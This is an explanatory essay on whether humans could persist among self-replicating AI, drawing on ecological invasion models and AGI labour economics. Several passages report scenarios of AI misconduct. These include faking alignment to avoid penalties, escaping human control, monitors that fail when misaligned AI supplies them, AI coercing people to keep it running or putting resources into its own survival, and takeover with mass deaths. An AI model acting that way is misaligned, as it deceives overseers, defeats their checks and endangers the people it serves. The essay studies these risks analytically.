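The required share depends heavily on the assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that humans would increase without AI. If humans would instead decline without AI, with $g$ at −0.1, the required share would be 0.6. If exposure had no upper limit, the required share would be $h/(b+h)$, or 0.5 here, however fast humans grew on their own. If $h$ were below $g/L$, which is 0.1 in this example, humans would increase even among entirely self-directed AI. Lo and Zhao chose the equation for simplicity and did not derive it from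 how people earn a living or raise children.

### What determines the aligned share?

Helping humans uses resources that AIs could otherwise use to replicate, so evolution might eliminate it. Lo and Zhao's answer to whether it would depends on failures that affect many AI instances at once. A lineage is a group of instances that share software and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from a few months to a year, a shock such as a software fault or a power shortage disables the whole lineage with probability $p$. Its instances then need someone to restore them.

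Suppose that humans restore only aligned instances, that AI cannot recover by itself, and that alignment costs a fraction $c$ of an instance's output in normal cycles. An entirely self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal cycles but disappears at the first shock. As with populations that face good and bad years, the lineage that eventually dominates is the one whose growth factor has the highest average logarithm. The part of this average that depends on $f$ is

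$$p \ln f + (1-p)\ln(1 - cf)$$

It is highest when $f = p/c$. If shocks occur in 10 per cent of cycles and alignment reduces output by 20 per cent, evolution favours an aligned share of 0.5, which is above the required 0.4. Lineages that behave this way leave more copies, even if no instance cares about humans or plans for the next failure.

In practice, humans would sometimes restore the wrong instances, and AI might recover partly on its own. Let $s$ be the probability that humans restore an aligned instance and $1-s$ the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let $R$ be AI's own capacity to recover divided by humans' capacity to restore it. If humans offer no other rewards, the favoured share is

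$$f = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1 - s + R)}{2s - 1}$$

or zero if this is negative, and never more than 1. With perfect targeting and $R$ at 0.2, the share falls from 0.5 to 0.32. With $s$ at 0.8 and no self-recovery, it is 0.2. In both cases evolution preserves some alignment, but less than humans need.

Lo and Zhao identify several ways in which even this alignment could erode. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, a growing AI population spreads it more thinly, which raises $R$ without any technical improvement in AI. AI lineages might also put output into their own recovery. In the model, alignment drops abruptly to zero once this protects them more per unit of output than helping humans does. Finally, checking how AI behaves takes effort, while the benefits of better AI may go to everyone. If people who check gain nothing extra, those who don't check have more descendants,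 and careful targeting disappears.

To see how often evolution might favour enough alignment, Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of parameters, drawn from illustrative ranges, assuming unlimited exposure and no self-recovery. Only 2.4 per cent met the required share. The figure rose to 36 per cent when humans also gave rewards in normal times worth 20 per cent of an instance's output. It reached 99.7 per cent when shocks were more frequent, targeting was more accurate, alignment was less of a disadvantage and the required share was lower, all at once. Lo and Zhao warn that these are not probabilities of coexistence, because nobody knows realistic values for the parameters. The spread from 2.4 to 99.7 per cent shows how heavily the result depends on the ranges chosen.

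### If AI cannot recover without humans

When AI cannot recover by itself, a decline in human numbers eventually weakens AI as well. Fewer people are left to restore it, so each shock removes more of the AI population. Exposure then falls, and humans can increase again. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers do not converge to zero in this case if exposure has an upper limit and humans' capacity to restore AI approaches zero as their numbers do.

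In a simulation with an aligned share of 0.20 and a required share of 0.32, AI grew and humans declined until AI collapsed. Humans then recovered, and once they were numerous, AI began to grow again. Lo and Zhao's proof sets no minimum for human numbers, so a real population could die out at the low point of such a cycle, as in the simplest predator–prey model.

The usual mutual invasibility test cannot be done here, because no AI population is established without humans. If people could no longer restore AI, the first shock would eliminate it. With a shock in 10 per cent of cycles and 50 cycles per human generation, the chance of at least one shock within a generation is 99.5 per cent. The same difficulty arises with the fig tree and its wasp, although they need each other and humans in this model do not need AI. Whether humans recover depends on their growth rate after AI has collapsed,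 $g$, which the model assumes to be positive.

This dependence protects only as many people as AI needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI population relies on the work of tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to track that number. If the number fell to a few thousand, AI systems might be able to coerce or persuade enough people to keep them running. Cotra also thinks AI could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

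Lee doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, because small jobs that robots cannot do are scattered across mines, forests and cable networks around the world. But Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society through workers who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. Humans in such a society might be rare compared with AI without being invaders in the ecological sense, because AI could not persist without them. Their numbers might depend more on how many workers AI needed than on how fast a free human population would grow.

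### If AI can recover on its own

The outcome changes if AI can recover from shocks and outgrow humans without help. Lo and Zhao consider a version of the model in which people's capacity to restore AI increases with their numbers, and each repair helps every instance, as a software patch does. A larger human population then makes alignment more valuable to AI lineages, so the aligned share rises and the human population grows faster. If human numbers fall, the aligned share falls too, which can reduce human numbers further.

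In the simulations, $p$ is 0.1, $c$ is 0.2, $s$ is 0.98 and the required share is 0.32. By the formula above, the favoured share is 0.48 when humans' capacity to restore AI is far greater than AI's own. It falls to the required 0.32 when human capacity is 5.8 times AI's own, and to zero at about 1.9 times. Evolution therefore favours enough alignment to keep humans growing once their population exceeds a certain size, and their further growth keeps that alignment favoured.

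Below that size, the outcome depends on whether humans become numerous enough to raise the aligned share to the required level before their growth turns negative. They can still increase while there is little AI, but the harm from too little alignment grows as AI does. Lo and Zhao show two runs with the same starting populations and parameters. In one, five shocks slowed AI's growth during the first human generation, and the aligned share passed 0.32 in the fourth. In the other, only one shock occurred in the first generation, so AI grew faster. Human growth turned negative before the share reached 0.32, and human numbers then fell towards zero. The share passed the required level within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs. This near-even split reflects the chosen starting point and is not a forecast.

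In this version, exposure depends on the ratio of humans to AI, while the capacity to restore AI depends on the number of people. Eight billion people could sustain a high aligned share even if AI heavily outnumbered them. If there were only a few thousand people, AI's own capacity to recover would far exceed their capacity to restore it, so the favoured share would be zero and the human growth rate among abundant AI would be $g - Lh$. With the values used in the table, this is −0.4 per generation, a loss of about a third.

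Under the usual interpretation of the test, AI would exclude humans, because AI can grow among humans but a few humans cannot grow among AI. However, in the same model, a large enough human population keeps growing. As with the earlier competitor that has a strong Allee effect, humans' negative growth rate when rare does not show that their numbers will ever fall that low. Crawley and Tanaka argue that a population of cooperating AI agents may also need a minimum size to grow.

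In their simulations of the race, Lo and Zhao assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever evolution favours, but they also simulated how long the adjustment takes after humans stop controlling which AI systems replicate. In three cases with 50 AI cycles per human generation, the mean aligned share in the first generation was still at least 0.87, although evolution favoured shares of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. Getting within 0.05 of those values typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least three centuries. Humans could therefore prosper for a long time under conditions that would eventually make them decline.

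### Is the relationship competition at all?

An invasion growth rate can describe partners as well as competitors, but several researchers doubt that humans and AI will be two separate, freely reproducing populations. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI to a domesticated species. Companies can choose to develop obedient AI systems, as breeders of dogs and cattle have favoured docile animals, even when the companies compete fiercely. They are replying to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept part of his argument, agreeing that AI that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

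In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control how AI reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The test fits only ecosystem scenarios. A farmer decides how many cattle to keep, so the cattle have no resident density of their own, and people who control AI's reproduction could likewise decide how much AI there is. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want this control to be centralized and complete because they fear that evolving AI could otherwise replace or dominate humans.

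*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) treats the relationship as a possible mutualism, in which both sides benefit. AI systems supply memory, prediction and physical help, and depend on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. In its mathematical model, humans and AI can reach a stable equilibrium, but only under suitable governance. Too little governance can let one side dominate, while too much can prevent useful development. Chakraborty does not regard AI as literally another species. Because the model assumes a mutual dependence that self-sufficient AI would lack, it is more useful for studying how to manage a partnership than for predicting whether one would last.

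Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg go further, suggesting that humans and AI might merge into a single evolutionary individual, much as two kinds of microbe once combined to form the ancestor of complex cells, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). The invasion test would then no longer apply, just as it does not apply to a cell and its parts. A merger would not necessarily be good for people, who might become components of something that AI coordinates.

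*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) challenges the hope that exchange, ownership or law will keep the relationship good for humans whatever AI's goals are. In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI that does not care about humans gives them resources only to obtain something in return, so it gives up at most the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need a fifth of the total to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that could produce 70 per cent of its output alone would gain from giving humans up to 30 per cent of the resources, which is enough. If it could produce 90 per cent alone, it would give them at most 10 per cent, half of what they need.

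Even the first case does not guarantee a good result, because a strong bargainer may pay humans only enough to keep them working. Humans who can be replaced by other humans have even less leverage, since they undercut each other. Mohseni finds that the ability to impose losses on AI could also protect humans, but only if those losses stay large relative to what AI can produce.

Very unequal partnerships can last in nature. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria and have persisted for over a billion years. But Mohseni points out that the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform their essential function. The number of horses and mules in the United States likewise fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. When the stronger partner keeps the weaker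 one, it usually controls its reproduction, and humans might be the domesticated partner in a world of far more capable AI.

AI that no longer needs humans might still leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing in that case, but thinks AI is unlikely to leave them alone if more resources would always help it achieve its goals. Humans could lose out without violence if AI outbid them for land and energy.

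Mohseni measures success by whether people are better off than before AI, not by whether their numbers grow. A population can become poorer and still grow, or become richer and have too few children to replace itself. Mohseni's argument therefore gives reasons to expect that humans would be worse off among self-sufficient AI that does not care about them, but it does not by itself show that the human invasion growth rate would be negative.

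Mohseni also applies an invasion test to AI. The resident is an aligned type of AI that leaves some resources to humans, and the invader is a rare misaligned type that leaves them none and so grows faster. The misaligned type can invade if the share that aligned AI gives up is larger than the expected penalty for misalignment. Suppose aligned AI leaves 20 per cent of resources to humans, and monitors detect half of misaligned systems and take away 30 per cent of each detected system's resources. The expected penalty is 15 per cent, so misalignment spreads. If monitors detected 80 per cent, the penalty would be 24 per cent and misalignment would die out. But if those monitors were drawn from the AI population, detection would weaken as misalignment spread, and misaligned systems would take over once they made up more than about 17 per cent of the population.

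Owners who try to breed good behaviour face a related problem, because penalties can favour AI that merely appears aligned. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, genuine alignment reduces replication by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Evolution then favours genuine alignment only if the penalty for apparent misbehaviour is between about 12 and 56 per cent of replication. Smaller penalties favour open self-direction, while larger ones favour faking because genuinely aligned systems lose too much replication to mistaken penalties.

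Mohseni argues that if owners keep control of AI, the outcome for everyone else depends on how much the owners care about them. The test would then compare two populations, people who control AI and people who don't.

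## What would a small human population live on in an economy run by AI?

A human population grows if it has more births than deaths. Lo and Zhao do not model how AI would affect either. One way to fill this gap is to list what births and deaths depend on, and ask which of these things AI would also use.

| Need | Would AI use it? | How AI could affect the human supply |
|---|---|---|
| Food | No | By taking or bidding up the land, water and energy that farms need |
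| Land | Yes, for data centres, factories and solar panels | Directly and through rents |
| Energy | Yes | Directly and through prices |
| Water | Yes, mainly for cooling and manufacturing | Directly and through prices |
| Safety | No | By harming or protecting people |
| The wish to have children | No | By changing incomes, free time and culture |

A population can be outcompeted for a resource other than food. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post by the economics writer Noah Smith, points out that horse feed became cheaper while motor vehicles were replacing horses. City land for stables and people's time to look after the animals had become scarce, and both were worth more in other uses. People can also lose resources to buyers who mean them no harm. For example, farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households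 short.

In a market economy, then, much depends on what people can afford. Most people today live mainly on wages, their own or a relative's.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could eventually push wages below subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive. AGI here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones.

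The argument begins with diminishing returns. In a standard model, an economy with labour $L$, capital $K$ (machines, buildings and so on) and technology $A$ produces

$$Y = A L^a K^b$$

and competition sets the wage equal to the extra output from one more worker, $aAL^{a-1}K^b$. Because $a$ is below 1, more labour means lower wages. Suppose $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.3. If AGI increases the supply of labour a hundredfold and nothing else changes, wages fall to 16 per cent of their previous level. Barnett thinks something like this could happen at first, because the world can add computers much faster than railways.

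But AGI would also build factories and do research. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, wages in the example fall only to 63 per cent of their previous level. They still fall because production also needs land, which investment cannot increase. A 58 per cent improvement in technology would offset the fall, and Barnett thinks technological progress could keep wages up for many years.

Barnett's long-run pessimism depends on the claim that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$ over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy push wages down as AGI continues to multiply.

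Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGI removes this limit because it can keep working at wages that would starve a person. Wages could then fall to the cost of running AGI, mainly its energy, which could be well below the cost of feeding a human who does the same work. Land that could grow food could also support computers, so enough AGI might make food too expensive for anyone who lived on wages alone.

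In the pre-industrial economy, people were better off when there were fewer of them, just as a species does better when rare if it is limited mainly by its own numbers. If AGI does the same work as people, losing nearly every human worker would barely reduce the supply of labour, so the survivors' wages would hardly rise. Their wages, and therefore their invasion growth rate, would depend on how much AI there was, just as an invader's growth depends on the density of the resident.

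Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal judgments and do not come from the model. People could still live on investments, government payments or charity, and Barnett is broadly optimistic that they will, so the guesses are not forecasts of starvation.

### What human work is worth

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a less bleak result from a similar starting point. In its model, computing power grows without limit and AI can do all economically valuable work. Wages then converge to the value of the computing needed to reproduce what a person does, or to less in some jobs that AI leaves to humans.

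Suppose that reproducing one person's work for a year takes computing power that could otherwise produce goods worth 50. An employer would not pay more than 50 for the person, but would gain by hiring them for anything less, because that frees the computing power for other uses. If the economy's computing power can do nine times as much work as its workers, the workers receive 10 per cent of all income. If it can do 999 times as much, they receive 0.1 per cent, although the wage is 50 in both cases. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has a similar result, in which replaceable workers earn exactly the price of AI while AI is replacing people.

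Whether 50 is enough to live on depends on what food costs. Restrepo argues that wages as a whole would be at least as high as before AGI. A small representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If markets were already using everyone efficiently, the move could not raise total output, so the group must have been contributing at least as much in the AI economy, and its wages reflect that contribution. Some kinds of worker could still lose while others gained.

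This argument assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, the people in the zone have to outbid the AI economy for it, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails. Restrepo adds that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that people's combined income from wages and scarce resources would rise in any case, because they own the land as well as their labour. That last point is true of humanity today, but it does not help a person who owns no land, or a population that has sold it. Barnett and Restrepo therefore disagree more about how scarce land will become and who will own it than about wages in general.

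### Can technical progress keep wages up?

Philip Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* shows that full automation reliably lowers wages only if two conditions hold: AI is a very close substitute for people, and doubling both labour and capital less than doubles output. Without the second condition, Trammell argues, a kilowatt-hour of electricity that can do a person's work becomes valuable itself, so the owners of power plants get rich but workers need not become poorer. This is a reply to the common worry that nobody will pay a decent wage for work that a robot can do with a kilowatt-hour.

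The second condition is currently weak, because only about 5 per cent of the world's income goes to the owners of natural resources. If that share stays the same, a hundredfold increase in labour and capital would reduce wages by about 21 per cent, and fairly modest technical progress would offset the loss. But the share would probably rise if solar panels and robot factories covered much of the Earth, which is the situation that concerns Barnett.

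Trammell also describes how wages could fall even if land is not scarce. Owners can invest either in tools for people or in robots that work alone. Suppose a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to the owners of its tools. If robots become 100 times as productive while human skills and tools do not improve, owners move their money into robots until people have a thousandth of the tools they had before, and wages fall by 90 per cent. If the tools improve as fast as the robots, wages rise.

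*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise finds that labour income can survive near-complete automation if better tools or more capital compensate for the shrinking number of tasks that need people.

The evidence from existing economies is encouraging. Autor and Kausik estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, although workers would receive a smaller share of income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI would lower wages only if it could replace labour much more easily than existing estimates suggest. But those estimates describe economies that still need people, and AI that could replace everyone would be well outside the range economists have been able to measure.

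### What comparative advantage guarantees

The best-known reply to fears about automation is the principle of comparative advantage. In David Ricardo's example, Portugal makes both cloth and wine with less labour than England does, but both countries gain if each specializes and they trade. In the same way, humans could find work even if AI were better at everything.

In Smith's example, a unit of computing could provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, and a human doctor $200 worth. If the same computing could earn $2,000 in an hour of engineering, its owner would earn less by using it for medicine, so the human doctor gets the patients.

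But the doctor's pay depends on computing staying scarce. If the same computing cost only $10, that $10 would buy a patient five times as much care from AI as the doctor provides in an hour, so the doctor's hour would be worth about $2. The doctor could still find work, but not at a wage that covered food. Smith doubts that the price would fall so far, because more AI would create more wealth and so more demand for AI. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of computing instead falls towards a fixed level as computing becomes abundant, and rises afterwards only if science keeps making each unit more productive. Barnett expects that kind of progress to end eventually.

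Smith thinks good wages are likely only if something limits AI without also limiting people. The difficulty of making chips is such a limit, and by one rule of thumb the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy and land are different because people need them too. If AI's owners could always turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

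The principle also assumes that both sides are free to refuse a trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a version of Ricardo's example in which England's dictator conquers Portugal. The dictator would still have each country make what it was relatively good at, but the Portuguese might gain nothing from it. Horses never chose to trade with their owners either.

If people can refuse to trade, trade leaves them at least as well off as they would be on their own. That guarantee is useful to a community with enough farmland, water and tools to feed itself, because the community can reject any offer that doesn't improve on subsistence. The guarantee is worthless to people with no land, because they would have nothing on their own.

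### Would anyone pay for human company?

Some services are valuable partly because a person provides them. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that bars still pay live bands even though recordings of better ones have existed for decades. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects that as machines make other goods cheap, a growing share of spending will go to a "relational sector" of such services.

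In principle, this could keep most income in human hands. Trammell gives an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction, and human performances at most one. If machine-made goods become abundant enough, an extra one adds almost no satisfaction, so people spend nearly all their money on performances.

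But Trammell doubts this will last. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, and people may always want more of some machine-made goods, such as extra years of life. Human services also take up the customer's time, so people may turn down even a free concert ticket if machines offer much better entertainment. The sector is small today, with wages in arts, entertainment and recreation making up less than 0.6 per cent of US output.

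A small human population would also struggle to live on selling human company, because most of the customers are human. If a thousand people spend a quarter of their income on one another's concerts, money moves around the group, but none comes in to pay for food from outside. These services can support the population as a whole only if AI systems, or the people who own them, buy them too.

### An illustrative budget

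If wages don't cover subsistence, the rest has to come from property or transfers, which include government payments and charity. Suppose subsistence costs 100 per person per year. The table shows five cases with invented numbers.

| Case | Wages | Property | Transfers | Total income | Cost of subsistence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 20 | 60 | 110 | 100 | +10 |
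| Transfers cut | 30 | 20 | 40 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| AI bids up land, people own none | 30 | 20 | 60 | 110 | 125 | −15 |
| AI bids up land, people own some | 30 | 50 | 60 | 140 | 125 | +15 |
| Transfers cut, population halved, survivors inherit everything | 30 | 40 | 40 | 110 | 100 | +10 |

In the first two cases, the AI population, wages and prices are the same, but people can live in only one of them because a policy differs. In the third and fourth, AI competes equally hard for land, but the higher rents ruin people who own no land and enrich those who own some. An ecologist who measured only how much land and energy AI used could not tell these cases apart.

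The last case shows how property could help a rare population. If human-owned assets keep their value as the population shrinks, each survivor's share grows. Transfers per person could rise or fall, because a few thousand people cost much less to support than billions but may also have less power to insist on support. If transfers per person fell, people would be worse off when there were fewer of them, as with an Allee effect.

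Property is very unevenly distributed today. According to Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, and the poorer half of households own about 1 per cent of the public shares that households hold. Around half of these poorer households' wealth is in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house provides shelter but would earn little in an automated economy. A family that spent its savings could probably never earn them back, because its labour would be worth too little. AI systems might also come to own property, in which case their profits would no longer go to people.

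Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. But owners could move robot factories to whichever country taxed them least, so taxing them effectively would require international agreement.

It is also unclear why governments would keep listening to people whose work they did not need. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some influence because they could cause damage, for example with engineered viruses. A reader objected that such weapons threaten humans more than states that run on machines, and that a state threatened by its people would have a reason to keep fewer of them. Threatening a state to secure transfers could therefore lead it to harm people deliberately.

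### Deliberate harm and protection

Competition harms people as a side effect of AI using something they need. AI could also kill people on purpose or spend resources to keep them alive, and either could matter more than competition. Suppose people have enough resources that, for every 1,000 of them, 15 are born and 10 die each year, so the population grows by 0.5 per cent a year. If violence kills another 10 per 1,000 each year, the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, even though nobody is short of food.

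In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt separates three ways people might die if AI systems with goals their developers did not intend seized nearly all power. AI might kill people to take or keep control. It might expand its industry until the Earth was no longer habitable. Or it might want people dead as an end in itself, which Greenblatt considers unlikely. Only the second resembles competition. Greenblatt makes a rough guess that about half of all people would die on average after such a takeover, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction, but describes the whole subject as very speculative.

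Greenblatt expects many people to survive industrial expansion because saving them would probably delay it by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach. Even an AI that cared very slightly about people might accept that. It might still not save them if it was impatient, was racing against other AIs, or never got around to such a minor goal.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI would not have a reason to spare the Earth just because doing so would take few resources. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky agree that protecting people would take few resources, so the question is whether AI would care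 at all. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that it would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive. One reader put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back as industry expands instead of dying passively, and therefore thinks that either relatively few would die or everyone would.

A protected human population may not be able to grow. Greenblatt mentions that AI could destroy the natural environment while keeping people alive in a shelter. The size of the shelter would limit the population, and whoever ran it could decide how many children people had. The population's invasion growth rate might be zero even though everyone was well fed and safe.

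### Resources and the number of children

Even a population with plenty of resources and full control over its members' lives may not grow. Birth rates have generally fallen as countries have become richer, and many rich countries now have too few births to replace their populations. If a population of 1,000 well-off people has 8 births and 10 deaths a year, it shrinks by 0.2 per cent a year and, at that rate, halves in about 350 years.

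An economy run by AI might change the reasons for having small families. Parents today often have fewer children so that they can spend more on each one's education, which raises the child's future wages. Trammell and Patel point out that this reason disappears if wages no longer matter much. However, if people live on inherited property, each additional child reduces the others' share. In the budget's starting case, suppose each person's property income of 20 comes from an estate divided between two children. With four children, each would receive 10, and the surplus would be gone.

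## Can the human invasion growth rate be estimated?

Nobody can estimate the rate directly today. No self-sufficient AI population has settled into a long-run pattern, no small group of people lives among one, and researchers have only one world to observe. They can measure some of the things that would affect the rate, such as births and AI's use of electricity. But they have to guess the rest, and depending on the guesses, a simple model gives anything from rapid human decline to rapid growth.

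### What is missing

Clark and colleagues warn that measuring coexistence requires ample data and strong assumptions, even for plants and animals. The table compares the requirements for a sound estimate with what is known in this case.

| What a sound estimate needs | Humans and AI today |
|---|---|
| A resident that has settled | AI is expanding fast and depends on people to build and repair it |
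| An invader that is rare beside the resident, but not so rare that accidents decide its fate | About 8 billion people, who are themselves the established population |
| No arrivals from outside | Any small community can draw people, food and money from the rest of humanity |
| Conditions that stay the same or vary in a regular way | AI systems change many times within one human generation |
| Repeated trials | One planet and one history |

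Clark and colleagues call a system transient if its populations have not yet settled into a steady pattern. Humans and AI are in this state, so a growth rate measured now would describe only the current stage of the transition.

The two populations also change at very different speeds. Lo and Zhao estimate that AI goes through 25 to 120 cycles of training and deployment in one human generation. Researchers can't tell whether a group of people replaces itself until its children grow up, and by then the AI systems around the group would have little in common with those at the start.

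Suppose researchers could hold AI constant. If births are random, the number of daughters per woman has a variance of about 1, so following 400 women for a generation would estimate the growth rate with a standard error of about 0.05. That is barely small enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1 per generation from zero. And since all 400 women would live through the same economy and politics, the study would still sample those conditions only once.

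Gathering evidence could also be dangerous, and we couldn't start again after human extinction as a biologist can after losing a culture. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect evidence about the danger typically requires someone to build powerful AI, which adds to the danger if there is any.

### What researchers can measure now

Births and deaths are the best-measured part. Figures in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) imply about 134 million births in 2024, or 16 for every 1,000 people. The death rate was roughly half that, so the population was growing by a little under 1 per cent a year.

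The current growth rate of the human population is a poor guide to its long-run growth, even without AI. High birth rates in the past have left the world with many young adults, who are now having children, and relatively few old people. The United Nations attributes 79 per cent of the population growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum. Similarly, an invading population that starts with mostly adults initially grows faster than its long-run rate.

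A better measure of long-run growth compares the number of births per woman with the replacement level, the number at which each generation produces another of the same size. Per generation, the growth rate is roughly

$$\ln\frac{\text{births per woman}}{\text{replacement level}}$$

The United Nations put births per woman at 2.25 worldwide in 2024. The usual figure for the replacement level is 2.1, but in the American Enterprise Institute's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde puts it closer to 2.2 for the world. In poorer countries, more girls die before they can have children, and in some, selective abortion reduces the number of girls born. A replacement level of 2.2 gives a long-run growth rate of only 0.02 per generation, so a population that is still adding tens of millions of people a year may have almost no long-run growth.

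The United Nations projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from its estimate of about 30 per cent a decade earlier. The projection assumes that fertility will recover slightly in many countries where women have fewer than two children on average. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak in 2056. Since demographers disagree by three decades about when today's population will peak, forecasts of a small population in an unfamiliar economy will be much less reliable.

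For AI, researchers can measure electricity use and computing power. The International Energy Agency put the electricity use of the world's data centres at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. If that rose to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, it would grow by an average of about 16 per cent a year. Computing power can grow much faster than electricity use, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. For example, if the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubled every nine months, it would grow 2.5-fold a year.

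If population size means computing power, as in Lo and Zhao's model, chip sales are the closest thing to a measure of AI's growth. But they reflect what people chose to buy, and don't show how fast AI would grow without buyers or where its growth would stop. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, quarterly sales would be about 100 times as large in five years, and the density of AI would still be far from steady.

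Knowing how much of one resource AI consumes, such as electricity, is a little like knowing the number of residents but not the competition coefficient. Other customers may lose nothing if new power plants supply all the extra electricity, but the same demand could raise everyone's bills in a region where the grid is already at its limit. Researchers would still need to know how higher bills affect births and deaths.

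Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems to illustrate a method of assessing the risks from AI applications. Such indicators might help governments notice or compare dangers. But to estimate a human invasion growth rate from an indicator, researchers would need to know how many extra deaths or missing births correspond to each of its values, and nobody has observed people in the relevant conditions.

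### A negative rate without competition

According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that human fertility has probably been below replacement since 2026. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* reports that more than two thirds of people live in countries with fertility below replacement. If a small human population among abundant AI also had too few births to replace itself, AI might not be the cause.

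The timing suggests that causes other than AI are involved. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to data from 236 countries since 1950, separating a trend common to all countries from trends specific to each. The common component peaked in 1978, long before today's AI. The country-specific trends now drive the decline in fertility, and 219 of them are downward. The decline has been concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women, which none of the usual explanations can account for. They suggest that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, but they call this a conjecture. The economist writing on Marginal Revolution suspects that the slow spread of birth control explains part of the decline.

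To see whether AI is responsible, researchers would have to compare the human growth rate with and without AI. Suppose that women in a small population living among AI have 1.8 children on average and that the replacement level is 2.1. The long-run growth rate is then −0.15 per generation. If the rate would also be −0.15 without AI, competition with AI is not causing the decline. If it would be −0.48 without AI (1.3 children per woman), AI is raising the growth rate, but not enough to stop the decline.

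The sign of the rate still matters in all these cases, because a population with a negative rate will not recover from rarity whatever the cause. But a negative rate is usually taken to mean that the resident excludes the invader, which would be wrong for a population that would disappear even without AI.

### How wide is the range?

Lo and Zhao's equation shows how much the unmeasured inputs matter. Among very abundant AI, humans grow at $g + L[fb - (1-f)h]$ per generation, where $g$ is growth without AI, $L$ the limit of exposure, $f$ the aligned share, $b$ the benefit and $h$ the harm. Suppose that $g$ is 0.1, $L$ is 1, $f$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, and $b$ and $h$ are each between 0.2 and 1. These ranges are only illustrative. The lowest and highest possible rates are

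$$0.1 + 0.3(0.2) - 0.7(1) = -0.54$$

$$0.1 + 0.7(1) - 0.3(0.2) = 0.74$$

The population loses 42 per cent of its members in each generation at the lower rate and slightly more than doubles at the higher one. After five generations, 1,000 people would become about 67 or about 40,000. If every combination of values in these ranges is equally likely, about a third of them give a decline. The ranges themselves are guesses, so that fraction is not the probability that humans would decline.

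The next table shows the effect of changing one input while the others stay in the middle of their ranges ($f$ at 0.5, $b$ and $h$ at 0.6). In the last row, growth without AI also varies, from the rate for 1.3 children per woman up to 0.1, which requires about 2.3 children per woman.

| Input that changes | From | To | Human growth rate per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned share | 0.3 | 0.7 | From −0.14 to 0.34 |
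| Benefit of aligned activity | 0.2 | 1 | From −0.10 to 0.30 |
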